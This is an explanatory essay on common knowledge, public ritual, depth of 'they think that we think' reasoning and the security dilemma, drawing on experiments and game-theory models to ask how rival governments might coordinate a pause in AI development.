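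The size of each estimate still affects how much trust a pause requires. With an estimate of 17 per cent, Beijing would pause only if it were about 53 per cent sure that Washington would too. Washington, with an estimate of 50 per cent, would need to be only about 11 per cent sure of Beijing. Some disagreements are too wide for any of this to help. If the forecasters' final figures were two governments' estimates of the danger in a race, the concerned side would want a joint pause if catastrophe was more than four times as bad as winning was good, and the sceptics only if it was more than about 830 times as bad.

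## How do public events and rituals create common knowledge?

A pause in AI development would be easier to reach if it were common knowledge that both governments feared AI enough to want one. Private messages are a poor way to create common knowledge, but people at a coronation or a football final seem to acquire it without effort. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that creating common knowledge is a large part of what ceremonies do.

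People obey a ruler more readily when they expect others to obey, so submitting to authority resembles a stag hunt with thousands of hunters. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz explained royal tours by their symbols, such as the townsmen who dressed up as Wisdom, Justice and other virtues when Elizabeth I travelled through England. Chwe objects that symbols alone would work as well on a small audience as on a large one, yet rulers went to great trouble to draw crowds. In a crowd, each onlooker sees that everyone else is looking, and knows that people further along the route will see the same thing.

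The argument also applies to smaller details of ritual. People in a circle can see each other's faces and check who is paying attention. Chwe finds circular seating in the kivas, the ceremonial chambers of the prehistoric American Southwest, in the festivals of the French Revolution and in the city hall of Fort Worth, Texas. Repetition also helps, because someone who hears a phrase for the tenth time learns nothing new from the words but can be surer that everyone else has heard it. If the words always come in the same order, even a person whose mind wandered can tell what the others heard. In a group dance, everyone can tell when someone stops paying attention because the pattern breaks.

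Everyday habits can also help create common knowledge. The French revolutionaries introduced new weights and measures, and citizens who could not tell how many of their neighbours supported the new regime could at least see them using its units. In Egypt, riots broke out in 1977 when President Sadat tried to raise the price of bread. The government later made the loaves smaller and mixed in cheaper corn flour. Buyers might notice the change in their own loaves, but they could not tell how many others had.

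Chwe uses the same idea to explain why tight circles of friends are good at organising protests but bad at spreading news. He compares two networks of thirty people in which everyone hears from three friends. When friends of friends are usually friends already, news from only about a third of the group reaches a given person within four steps, compared with news from almost everyone when they are usually strangers. But people whose friends know each other have a better idea of what their friends know, which helps them organise protests.

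Other scholars have attributed the power of ritual to the excitement of rhythm or the emotion of being in a crowd. Chwe replies that rhythm could excite people one at a time, and that someone singing the national anthem alone on a national holiday can feel united with others she cannot hear. He also cites a close observer of an American protest against the Vietnam War, who saw about 250 students milling around a barricade and arguing over whether it was a good idea. These replies show that emotion is not the whole explanation, but a ceremony could easily both stir people and inform them about each other.

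### Evidence from television advertising

Chwe tested his argument on advertisers, whose spending on publicity is recorded. Some products are worth more to a buyer when other people buy them too. One was Apple's Macintosh, which could not easily exchange data with other computers. Apple introduced it during the 1984 Super Bowl, the American football final and the country's most popular regular broadcast. Viewers learned both that the computer existed and that millions of others had just heard of it. Between 1989 and 2000, Super Bowl advertisers ran 86 commercials for beer, 71 for soft drinks and 70 for cars, but only two each for batteries, motor oil and breakfast cereal.

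For a more systematic test, Chwe examined 119 brands that advertised on three American networks in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. He classed 18 as "social": computers, the US Army, and things people typically consume with guests or friends, such as beer, wine and pizza.

| | Social brands | Other brands |
|---|---|---|
| Number of brands | 18 | 101 |
| Average audience, in households | 7.1 million | 5.6 million |
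| Average cost per thousand households | $10.20 | $5.40 |

Makers of social brands advertised on more popular programmes and paid almost twice as much to reach each household. Much of the difference came from the kind of people watching. When Chwe adjusted only for the time of year, social brands paid $4.29 more per thousand households. When he also adjusted for viewers' age, sex, income and region, and for how many different households each campaign reached, the premium fell to $1.17, or about 20 per cent.

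Chwe considers several other explanations. Popular programmes might make commercials more memorable or persuasive, viewers might take expensive advertising as a sign of a good product, networks might bargain harder over their hits, and cautious advertisers might like predictable audiences. Any of these could explain why advertising on popular programmes costs more per viewer, but Chwe sees no obvious reason why they should matter more to brewers than to battery makers. Social brands paid more whether their campaigns reached few households or many, which counts against the idea that they were paying to reach people who rarely watch television and see only the hits. Heavy advertising doesn't explain the difference either, because many other brands spent similar amounts in total and paid much less per household.

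The weakest point in Chwe's evidence is his list of social brands, because 13 of them are beers. He accepts that his results may reflect something about beer drinkers. Cameras and razors, which he did not class as social, cost $10.70 and $9.70 per thousand households to advertise, about as much as beer. The prices are also estimates based on what the networks reported, not on actual sales.

Even if the premium is real, advertisers may be paying for something less than common knowledge. Chwe gives the example of Master Lock, which advertised during the Super Bowl for twenty years in a row. A person buying a padlock doesn't much care whether other people buy the same one, but wants thieves to know that it is tough. The buyer only needs a belief about what thieves know, with no further levels. The data suggest that advertisers value an audience whose members know about each other, but don't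 show how many levels of knowledge advertisers need.

### Being there together

In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), Clark and Marshall asked how people get from seeing an event to having common knowledge of it. In their example, Ann asks Bob whether he has seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". The early edition of the newspaper listed the film as *A Day at the Races*, and the late edition corrected this to *Monkey Business*. Ann has read the correction and can tell that Bob has too, but Bob doesn't know that she has, so he may think she means *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall then add pencil marks and a mirror to the story to show that Bob could still misunderstand the question even if he and Ann shared further levels of knowledge. In principle, Ann would have to check infinitely many levels before speaking, yet people ask such questions without hesitating.

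Clark and Marshall argue that people look for an occasion when both of them were openly present with the thing in question. If Ann and Bob had read a correction together, she could infer that it was common knowledge without checking each level of what they know about each other's knowledge. This applies Lewis's idea of a shared basis, and it assumes that both were looking at the same time, were paying attention, and draw normal conclusions from what they see. According to Clark and Marshall, weaker evidence of having been together requires stronger assumptions.

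People can also base common knowledge on belonging to the same community. Two educated Americans can assume that they both know who George Washington was, but only if it is common knowledge between them that they are both educated Americans. They must first establish this, usually through something they witness together.

These shortcuts can fail in unfamiliar settings. Chwe describes a psychologist at a Xerox laboratory whose office had a video link to a colleague's. Both were changing for jujitsu, and he hung his jacket over his camera. She could no longer see him, so she assumed he could no longer see her, and forgot that her camera was still on.

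### Do people act on it?

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which pairs of people online played a butcher and a baker for real money. Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work together for a larger one, which they would earn only if their partner made the same choice. The researchers varied what the players knew about the gains from working together. Some knew only about the gains, some also knew that their partner knew, and some knew that their partner knew that they knew. Others learned of the gains from a public announcement, which gave both players common knowledge. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, 1,033 people took part across four experiments.

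More people tried to work together when they had common knowledge than when they had only private or shared knowledge. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that justifies the risk of cooperating. But unlike rival governments, the players had no reason to deceive each other, because a player who worked alone earned the same whatever their partner did.

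Such experiments also don't show that players think about each other's minds. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) point out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that corals use the full moon as a public signal to release their eggs and sperm together, without thinking about what other corals know. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people directly about the beliefs of characters in short stories. In one story, Edward and Sally both watch a car crash in front of them. In another version, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate, who adds that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that Sally has heard about it.

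When the event was public, participants were on average 88 per cent confident that the characters knew about it. Their confidence was 76 per cent for beliefs with two layers of "knows that", 74 per cent with four and 73 per cent with six. It was far lower for such beliefs when only one character knew about the other. When asked whether a belief with any number of layers would be justified, 63 per cent of participants said yes after a public event. When only one character knew about the other, 23 per cent said yes, although the right answer was no. People seem to infer common knowledge from public events, and some also infer it where it doesn't exist.

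### A soap opera in Oaxaca

A custom can survive even when most people privately reject it. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area did. *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025) argues that correcting such a mistaken belief one person at a time may not change much, because each person may think that her neighbours still hold it.

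The political scientist Eric Arias tested this in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican village of about 2,500 people. Working with UNESCO, he had a 57-minute audio soap opera made about a loving husband who becomes violent. The village loudspeaker broadcast it once from the roof of the town hall. Steep ground kept the sound from reaching part of the village, which gave Arias four groups to compare:

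- **Meeting:** households within earshot that he invited to listen together next to the town hall.
- **Loudspeaker:** other households within earshot.
- **CD:** households out of earshot that received a private recording, with hints that few others had one.
- **Nothing:** the remaining households out of earshot.

Over the next few days, interviewers questioned 340 people in 200 households. The CD had no detectable effect, although every household that received one played it. Compared with people in the CD households, people invited to the meeting were 16 percentage points more likely to say they would teach a child that housework is as much a man's job as a woman's. They were 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife, and 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. They also thought their community took the violence more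 seriously, by about 0.65 standard deviations. The loudspeaker alone changed what people thought their neighbours believed, but there was weaker evidence that it changed their own attitudes and actions.

Chwe takes this to mean that the soap opera worked only when it was common knowledge. The experiment supports the value of publicity, especially because the script told all listeners, including those with CDs, that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. Hearing privately what others thought was evidently not enough. But Arias could not randomize who lived within earshot, though the two areas were similar in the characteristics he could check. Only about a quarter of the households invited to the meeting sent anyone. Those who went could discuss the programme afterwards, which may explain part of the effect. The interviews also took place too soon to show whether the effect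 lasted.

Inviting people to the meeting also made them more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that they may have learned from the broadcast how common the violence was without learning what to do about it. A public warning about AI could make governments more pessimistic in the same way if it convinced each of them that the danger was real and that nobody had a plan.

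### A theory of nearly everything

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who worked on both sets of experiments with pairs, has made the broadest case for the importance of common knowledge. He began by asking why people hint when they could speak plainly, and answered that a euphemism, unlike a blunt statement, does not create common knowledge. In his 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, he applies the idea to political power, financial bubbles, laughter, tears, road rage, anonymous donations and sudden revolutions. He told the Harvard Gazette (*Why is your head not exploding?*, 2025) that people are constantly working out whether something is common knowledge, usually without being aware of it.

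The Guardian's *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows by Steven Pinker review* (2025) calls the book enlightening and provocative but says it does not offer a deeper analysis of humans as creatures of language. It adds that the mutual trust Pinker explores could not survive without social markers of solidarity. That is a fair point about the experiments too. Two strangers can learn from a loudspeaker what they would both gain from cooperating, but a villager listening with her neighbours already has a lifetime of reasons to trust some of them and not others.

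The theory can also make common knowledge sound more necessary than it is. In Marshall's *New Scientist* summary of Pinker's account of revolutions, people can confidently take to the streets only when they have common knowledge. But Chwe observes that some militants will protest even if few others do, and moderates can join once they see a crowd. Pinker's list of examples is much longer than the list of experiments, and some of them may need only one or two levels of belief.

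### From crowds to governments

None of these studies involved governments. Crowds need ceremonies partly because their members cannot all talk to each other, whereas the leaders of two governments can. According to Heady, in *Ringing the First Bell*, very small groups can coordinate through ordinary human empathy, while larger ones need something more, such as the ceremony that opens the Russian school year. Two leaders are a very small group, but each also depends on thousands of officials, officers and engineers who are not part of their conversations. A public act such as a joint declaration can reach all of these people.

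Ceremonies also help only in situations like a stag hunt, where each person wants to take part if enough others do. Chwe limits his argument to such cases.

Governments learn much of what they know about each other by spying, which produces a different kind of knowledge from sitting in a circle. In their second study, De Freitas and colleagues used a video of a similar situation, in which two security guards see a coffee spill and each learns from surveillance footage that the other watched him see it. Each knows that the other knows about the spill, and knows that the other knows this, but they still lack common knowledge.

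Suppose American satellites detect that a Chinese data centre has paused its machines, and Washington learns from an intercepted message that Beijing knew the satellites were watching. Washington can infer that Beijing meant the pause to be seen. But Beijing doesn't know about the intercept, so it cannot count on Washington having understood. Beijing might learn of the intercept from another secret source, but then Washington would not know that Beijing knew. As long as each side hides its sources, each new discovery leaves the other side unaware of what has just been learned. If Beijing instead invited American inspectors into the building, both governments would see the idle machines and see each other seeing them.

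Clark and Marshall's three assumptions are also harder to make about governments than about two people at a table. Intelligence reports on the same event may reach the two governments weeks apart, a leader may never read them, and each side's analysts may draw different conclusions. A government that overlooks these problems could repeat the Xerox psychologist's mistake of misjudging what the other side can see.

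Two sides can watch an event together, such as a test of an AI system, and still interpret it differently. Chwe notes that common knowledge depends on shared symbols, so the townsmen who dressed in costume for Elizabeth I would have baffled a Javanese king's subjects. The meaning of a ceremony can also reverse even when the audience stays the same. Public executions were meant to frighten the crowds, but the crowds sometimes freed the condemned man.

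Chwe's account of ritual language suggests a partial remedy for misunderstandings between the two governments. Rituals use a small vocabulary in a fixed order, which leaves little room for misinterpretation. The governments could likewise agree before a test which results would count as dangerous and what each would say if they occurred. They would then be less likely to misread each other's words, though a government that planned to race in secret could still make the agreed statements.

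## How many steps of "they think that we think" do people take?

The electronic mail game and global games depend on reasoning that can run through dozens of levels, but in most experiments people take only one or two steps. This could matter for two governments, because a mistaken belief at the fifth level cannot start a race if neither side thinks past the second.

### Two-thirds of the average

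Economists often measure depth of reasoning with a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Two-thirds of the average can never be more than 67, so nobody has a reason to name a higher number. If everyone stays at or below 67, nobody has a reason to go above 44, and repeating the argument leads to zero. If it were common knowledge that all the players were rational, they would all name zero.

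Level-k models assume that each player stops after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks a number at random, which is 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, so she names two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and names 22, a level-3 player names 15, and a level-4 player names 10.

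In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) instead assume that a player believes all the others take fewer steps than she does, though not necessarily the same number. They use a standard formula, the Poisson distribution, to calculate the share of players at each step from the average number of steps. If the average is 1.5, a two-step player thinks that 40 per cent of the others take no steps and 60 per cent take one. She therefore expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 27.

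| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess | Share of players in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (average) | 50 (average) | 22% |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33% |
| 2 | 22 | 27 | 25% |
| 3 | 15 | 24 | 13% |
| 4 | 10 | 23 | 5% |

In the level-k model, a player's guess gets closer to zero with each added step of reasoning. In the cognitive hierarchy model, guesses level off at about 22, because even players who reason many steps ahead take into account that many others reason few steps or none.

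In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel 1995), groups of 15 to 18 students played the game for a prize of about $13. The 67 students who played the two-thirds version chose 37 on average, and none of them chose zero. Almost half chose numbers close to the level-1 or level-2 guess, and no more than about one in ten went further. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so a student who reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to one who stopped after two steps.

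The same students played four rounds, and their numbers fell each time. In one group, the average dropped from 40 to 17. Nagel found that most students took the previous round's average as their new starting point and that two steps from there remained the most common choice, so they were not thinking more deeply. Rivals who get better at predicting each other may likewise have learned from experience without reasoning any further.

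Camerer and colleagues found that an average of one to two steps accounts for behaviour in nearly a hundred games, and they suggest assuming an average of 1.5 for new games.

### A ring of four players

A guess of 33 is weak evidence of how someone thinks, since she may just like the number. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, devised a test that depends less on assumptions about why people choose what they do. Four players form a ring, and each chooses one of three actions. Each player's earnings depend on their own action and the next player's, with player 1 coming after player 4. But one of player 4's actions earns him the most whatever player 1 does.

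Player 4 therefore only has to be rational to choose well. Player 3 can predict his choice if she believes he is rational. Player 2 can predict hers if he believes that she believes player 4 is rational, and player 1 needs one more level of belief.

The game came in two versions that differed only in player 4's payoffs, so his best action was different in each. Every subject played all four positions in both versions. A subject who switched actions between versions only as player 4 was responding only to her own payoffs. If she also switched as player 3, she had taken player 4's rationality into account, and if she switched in all four positions, she had reasoned through the whole chain of players.

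| What the subject's choices imply | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| She is rational | 93% |
| She also believes that others are rational | 71% |
| She also believes that others believe this | 44% |
| She also holds such beliefs at one further level or more | 22% |

The 22 per cent might have taken more steps in a larger ring. The classification is also somewhat rough. Kneeland's supplement has data on 116 people. She classed 109 of them as rational, but 30 of those 109 fit their assigned level only if one allows for a mistake.

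### Limited ability, or a low opinion of others?

People may stop after a few steps because they cannot reason further, or because they doubt that the other players would. Results from a two-player guessing game point to limited ability. With two players, the lower number always wins, so zero is the best choice whatever the other player does. Yet Camerer and colleagues report that 24 students at Pasadena City College chose 54 on average. At the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), 24 students averaged 22, and their most common choice was zero.

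Other experiments show that how deeply people reason also depends on what they expect of their opponents. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, told subjects that they were playing against fully rational computers. Subjects then reasoned more deeply than they did against choices that people had made. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, modified the ring game to identify people who reason about an opponent without assuming that he is rational. Such a person might suspect that her opponent always picks whichever action could pay his lucky number. If the experimenters rearrange his payoffs, she will expect him to choose differently and adjust her own choice. At least 60 per cent of subjects reasoned about the other players at more levels than those at which they assumed rationality,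 and these subjects earned more on average.

People's depth of reasoning also varies from game to game. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber found no correlation between people's estimated levels in two families of games. Chen and colleagues found more consistency when subjects faced computer opponents, but only about 38 per cent stayed at the same level in both the ring game and a guessing game, 6 percentage points more than expected by chance.

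Even a good measurement of how many steps of this reasoning a leader takes in one setting would be little help in predicting how many she would take in another. The number would depend partly on the opponent, because a leader who thinks a rival government is impulsive has less reason to work out what it thinks of her.

### Do leaders think further ahead?

Camerer and colleagues estimated the average number of steps for many groups that played the two-thirds game, including some senior people.

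| Group | Players | Average guess | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| American high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Training in this kind of problem seems to matter more than seniority. But the samples are small, and the estimate for the chief executives could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8 steps. Taking few steps is not necessarily a failure, since the best number to name against the Caltech board would have been 28.

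Political scientists take a more favourable view of elites' reasoning. *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* describes a study that gave a version of the guessing game to college students and to more than a hundred senior Americans, including members of Congress, trade negotiators, executives and civil servants. The article presents strategic reasoning as one way elites differ from other people. In a review, Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor likewise argue that highly experienced elites are more likely to show the attributes of rational decision-making, and note that nearly all the experiments use students. But the guessing-game researchers found their volunteers through personal contacts over almost two years, so these may not be typical leaders, and none of the groups consisted of military commanders.

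Leaders in a crisis also have more at stake than people in a laboratory. In a related guessing game, Camerer and colleagues estimated that players took about twice as many steps when they could win $4 a round instead of $1. No one knows whether the effect continues up to the stakes of a nuclear crisis.

### Judging depth from letters

Researchers can also look for depth of reasoning in what people write. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) sets out rules for scoring messages between teammates in guessing games. A player is at level 1 if she writes that everyone will choose about 50 to 55, so her team should choose about 35. She is at level 2 if she sees that others will also make this calculation and responds to it, and at level 3 if she also sees that some of them will be at level 2.

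One could score the letters that Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 in the same way, but the scores would be much less reliable. Team-mates share a prize, so they have good reason to explain what they really think, whereas a leader writes to an adversary to influence him. A leader who writes "you know that we would respond" is describing what his adversary believes about his side, but he may only be making a threat. He may also think hard about his adversary's beliefs and choose not to mention them.

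Advisers may have supplied the reasoning in the letters, and the letters may leave out what mattered most. In 1962, the two governments settled part of the deal, a secret trade of missiles, by word of mouth. If a letter contains three levels of reasoning, somebody on that side could reason that far, but the absence of such reasoning is almost no evidence that nobody could. Minutes and recordings of a government's private discussions would be better evidence, because the speakers were trying to persuade their own colleagues rather than the enemy.

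### When shallow reasoning helps

Shallow reasoning can make coordination possible in the electronic mail game, where perfectly rational players choose the safe action no matter how many messages arrive. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, starts with a player who takes no steps of reasoning and always chooses the bold action. A one-step player expects the other to be bold, so she is bold too whenever she knows that conditions are good.

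In the earlier version with 10 per cent losses, suppose that a two-step Alice has sent one message and received no answer. If Bob is a one-step player, he will be bold only if her message reached him, so being bold is worth −0.58 to her on average, as before. If he takes no steps, he will be bold either way, and being bold is worth 1 to her. She should therefore be bold if she thinks the chance that Bob takes no steps is above 37 per cent. In the cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps, she puts that chance at 40 per cent, so she is bold. If we work through the higher levels in the same way, we find that every Bob is bold once he has received a message, and every Alice is bold once she has received a reply.

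Strzalecki proves that some finite number of messages is enough for everyone, however deeply they think, provided that deep thinkers believe many others think much less deeply than they do. This holds even for players with no limit on their reasoning, if they believe that fewer than a third of the others are like themselves. It fails in the level-k model because each player believes that the other is exactly one level below. Players at higher levels therefore need more messages, and a level-10 Alice plays safe until her screen shows 6.

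In the early rounds of an experiment by Camerer, which Strzalecki describes, nobody who saw six or more messages played safe, which fits this account. But as people gained experience, they wanted more and more messages before they would be bold, until they wanted more than the experiment allowed. They may have started to think further ahead, or to expect others to. Two governments that face a decision about AI only once might behave more like beginners, but long practice at outguessing each other could make them harder to reassure.

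Strzalecki's result also requires the player who takes no steps to be bold more than two-thirds of the time. If that player tosses a coin, as Camerer and colleagues usually assume, a one-step player does better to play safe, and so does everyone who takes more steps.

### When it does harm

The outcome of a stag hunt can also depend on what a government expects an unthinking rival to do. A one-step player who expects the other to choose by coin toss takes the risk-dominant action, and players who think further do the same. In the earlier worked example, two such governments would pause only if they put the danger above about 18 per cent.

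A third power would make cooperation harder. Suppose that hunting the stag pays 1 if everyone joins in and nothing otherwise, while hunting a hare always pays 0.4. A one-step player assumes that the others choose at random. With one partner, she expects the stag to pay 0.5 on average, so she hunts it. With two, she expects both to join in only a quarter of the time, so she hunts the hare. Camerer and colleagues note that larger groups do fail more often in such experiments.

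A leader may instead assume that the rival will race whatever happens, and so see no reason to find out whether the rival is just as frightened as he is. He will then race even when the danger is so high that a modest chance of the rival pausing would justify holding back.

Reasoning through fewer steps can still prevent some mistakes. In another version of the worked example, both governments put the danger at 15 per cent, but Washington raced because it thought Beijing believed that Washington put it at only 5 per cent. If Washington had asked only whether Beijing was afraid, it would have seen that Beijing was, expected Beijing to pause, and paused too. If Beijing had also stopped at that question, both would have paused. But if Beijing had gone one step further and really had underestimated Washington's fear, it would have raced while Washington paused.

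## Why does each side need to know that the other is only defending itself?

Rivals can make a damaging mistake without reasoning past the second step. A state that buys weapons to defend itself knows why it bought them, but its neighbours see only the weapons. They feel less safe and buy their own, which frightens the first state. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. According to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), the result is a tightening spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off.

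Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* traces the problem to an uncertainty in all human relations. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described it in 1951. He wrote that a statesman feels his own fear vividly but cannot understand why the other side should be nervous, because he knows he means it no harm. The statesman forgets that the other side cannot see into his mind.

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. If attacking is easier, a state can hardly make itself safe without threatening its neighbour, and in a crisis both have a reason to strike first. If the weapons look different, a peaceful state can build fortifications instead of tanks, and its neighbour can see which it chose.

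| | Offensive and defensive arms look different | They look the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | Very stable | A security dilemma, but both sides can often be safe at once |
| **Offence has the advantage** | Aggression is possible, but aggressors give themselves away | Most dangerous |

Jervis thought that the continental powers went to war in 1914 partly because each believed that whoever struck first would gain a major advantage, which made it too dangerous to wait and find out what the others intended. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) cites this argument and adds that offensive and defensive weapons differ little in practice.

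### A mistake about what the rival knows

Butterfield's statesman holds a false second-order belief. He knows his own intentions and assumes that his rival knows them too. Baliga and Sjöström quote a 1999 newsletter reporting that people in India often said Pakistan "understands" that India has no hostile designs on it. But many people in Pakistan feared that a major Indian attack could destroy their country.

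This mistake changes how a state interprets its rival's actions. Suppose India thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Pakistan is aggressive, and then sees Pakistan buy tanks. If India assumes that Pakistan knows it has nothing to fear, it will conclude that only an aggressive Pakistan would buy them, and become certain that Pakistan is aggressive. Now suppose India realises that a peaceful Pakistan might also be frightened. If a peaceful Pakistan would be 80 per cent likely to buy the tanks and an aggressive one would certainly buy them, the chance that Pakistan is aggressive rises only to about 12 per cent.

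The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner visited the Soviet Union and reported in 1961 that Soviet citizens' distorted picture of Americans mirrored the American picture of them. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, finds the same pattern between the United States and China. Each side regards itself as benevolent and expects its good intentions to be obvious.

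### How a small suspicion spreads

Jervis thought arms races continue partly because leaders do not understand the spiral, but Baliga and Sjöström show that even leaders who understand it perfectly can be caught in it.

In their model, two leaders decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs a leader *c*. She gains *μ* if she alone has the weapon and loses *d* if only her rival has it. Only she knows her own *c*, which can include scruples and political interests as well as money. One leader's cost reveals nothing about the other's, unlike the private signals in a global game.

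Let *d* be 10 and *μ* be 0.4, and let each leader's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. A leader whose cost is below 0.4 will build regardless of what her rival does. Each leader has a 5 per cent chance of being such a committed aggressor, and any other leader would prefer that neither side built.

A leader whose cost of building is 0.8 will build if there is a 5 per cent chance that her rival will, because building saves her an average loss of 0.5 and brings an average gain of 0.38, a total of 0.88. Every other leader whose cost is below 0.88 builds for the same reason, which raises the chance that a leader builds to 11 per cent. At 11 per cent, leaders with costs up to about 1.46 build too, which raises the chance to 18 per cent, and then to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. Both sides certainly build, although it is about 90 per cent likely that neither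 is a committed aggressor.

The suspicion spreads this far only if enough leaders are nearly aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström require that, for every possible cost *c*, the chance that a leader's cost is *c* or less is at least *c*/*d*. If 5 per cent of leaders were still committed aggressors but all the others had costs between 4 and 8, the suspicion would stop at once, because none of the others would build in response to a 5 per cent risk.

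Limited reasoning could also stop it. If leaders began by expecting only committed aggressors to build, and reasoned for no more than two rounds, the chance of building would be 18 per cent. But if leaders began by assuming that a rival was equally likely to build or not, they would build at any cost below 5.2, which means 65 per cent of them would build.

The spiral occurs only if there is doubt on both sides. Suppose it became common knowledge that one leader's cost was above 0.88. Only a committed aggressor would then build against her, so she could hold back, and so could a rival who was not a committed aggressor. In this model, it could be enough for either Washington or Beijing to prove that it was peaceful, provided that it knew it had succeeded.

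Talk can also help, even though every leader wants her rival to hold back, no matter what she plans to do herself. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the leaders first declare themselves doves or hawks. The most peaceful leaders say "dove", but so do the most aggressive, who hope to arm against a trusting rival. Those in between would hold back if they were sure of the rival, but they say "hawk" because they do not want to risk trusting an aggressive leader who says "dove". Two hawks can trust each other, so neither arms, while a hawk and a dove both arm. When two doves meet, the peaceful ones hold back and the aggressive ones arm. Because the leaders in between have identified themselves, suspicion can no longer spread through them to the peaceful ones.

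With the numbers above, Baliga and Sjöström's formulas imply that talk raises the chance of neither side building from zero to about 44 per cent. They also give a 24 per cent chance that a false dove arms against someone who trusted it. If *μ* were 0.04, so that only one leader in 200 was a committed aggressor, the chance that neither built would be about 73 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström's example of a false dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without intending to keep it. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms-control agreements with it.

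Talk of this kind doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a later model in which hostility on one side encourages hostility on the other when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, one side's hostility makes the other more cautious. A government that expected the first superintelligence to bring dominance would see a large advantage in moving first.

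### Reassurance by deeds

A government can also try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an action that a hostile government would lose too much by imitating. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when this succeeds. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out his model with simple payoffs. In it, each state is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type.

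| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and its rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and its rival defects | −1 | −1 |

The states play twice, and the second round decides the main issue. Suppose that each thinks the other is one-third likely to be benign, and that the first round matters as much as the second. A hostile state loses 1 by cooperating in the first round, whatever its rival does. Doing so might fool a benign rival into cooperating in the second round, which would bring the hostile state 2. Since only one rival in three is benign, the expected gain is only 2/3, so the hostile state does not pretend. A benign state loses 1 by cooperating with a hostile rival but gains 1 by cooperating with a benign one, so it loses 1/3 on average by cooperating in the first round. It too can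 expect 2/3 from the second round, so it cooperates, and each state learns whether the other is benign.

The gesture must be neither too small nor too large. In this example, it reveals whether each state is benign or hostile if the first round matters between two-thirds and twice as much as the second. Kydd concludes that a suitable gesture exists however little the two sides trust each other, but the range narrows quickly as trust falls. With the same payoffs and a 10 per cent chance that each state is benign, the first round must matter between 20 and 25 per cent as much as the second. Below that range, hostile states would sometimes fake the gesture, and above it benign states would not dare to make it. If two governments value the same concession differently, it could easily fall outside so narrow a range for one of them.

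The best-known case is Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He promised to cut his armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, within two years, without asking for anything in return. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. The Soviet Union would also withdraw assault troops and river-crossing equipment. Its army would have needed all of these to overrun West Germany, but could spare them if it meant to stay behind its own lines. The Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons, so the cuts did not leave it defenceless.

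The speech did not convince everyone. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. By November 1990 the two alliances had signed a treaty limiting their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. But by then Moscow had also let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, a signal that required a far greater sacrifice, so it is hard to say how much the troop cuts achieved alone. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, and a hostile leader who was short of money might have made the same cuts, in which case they were weaker evidence of defensive intentions than they seemed.

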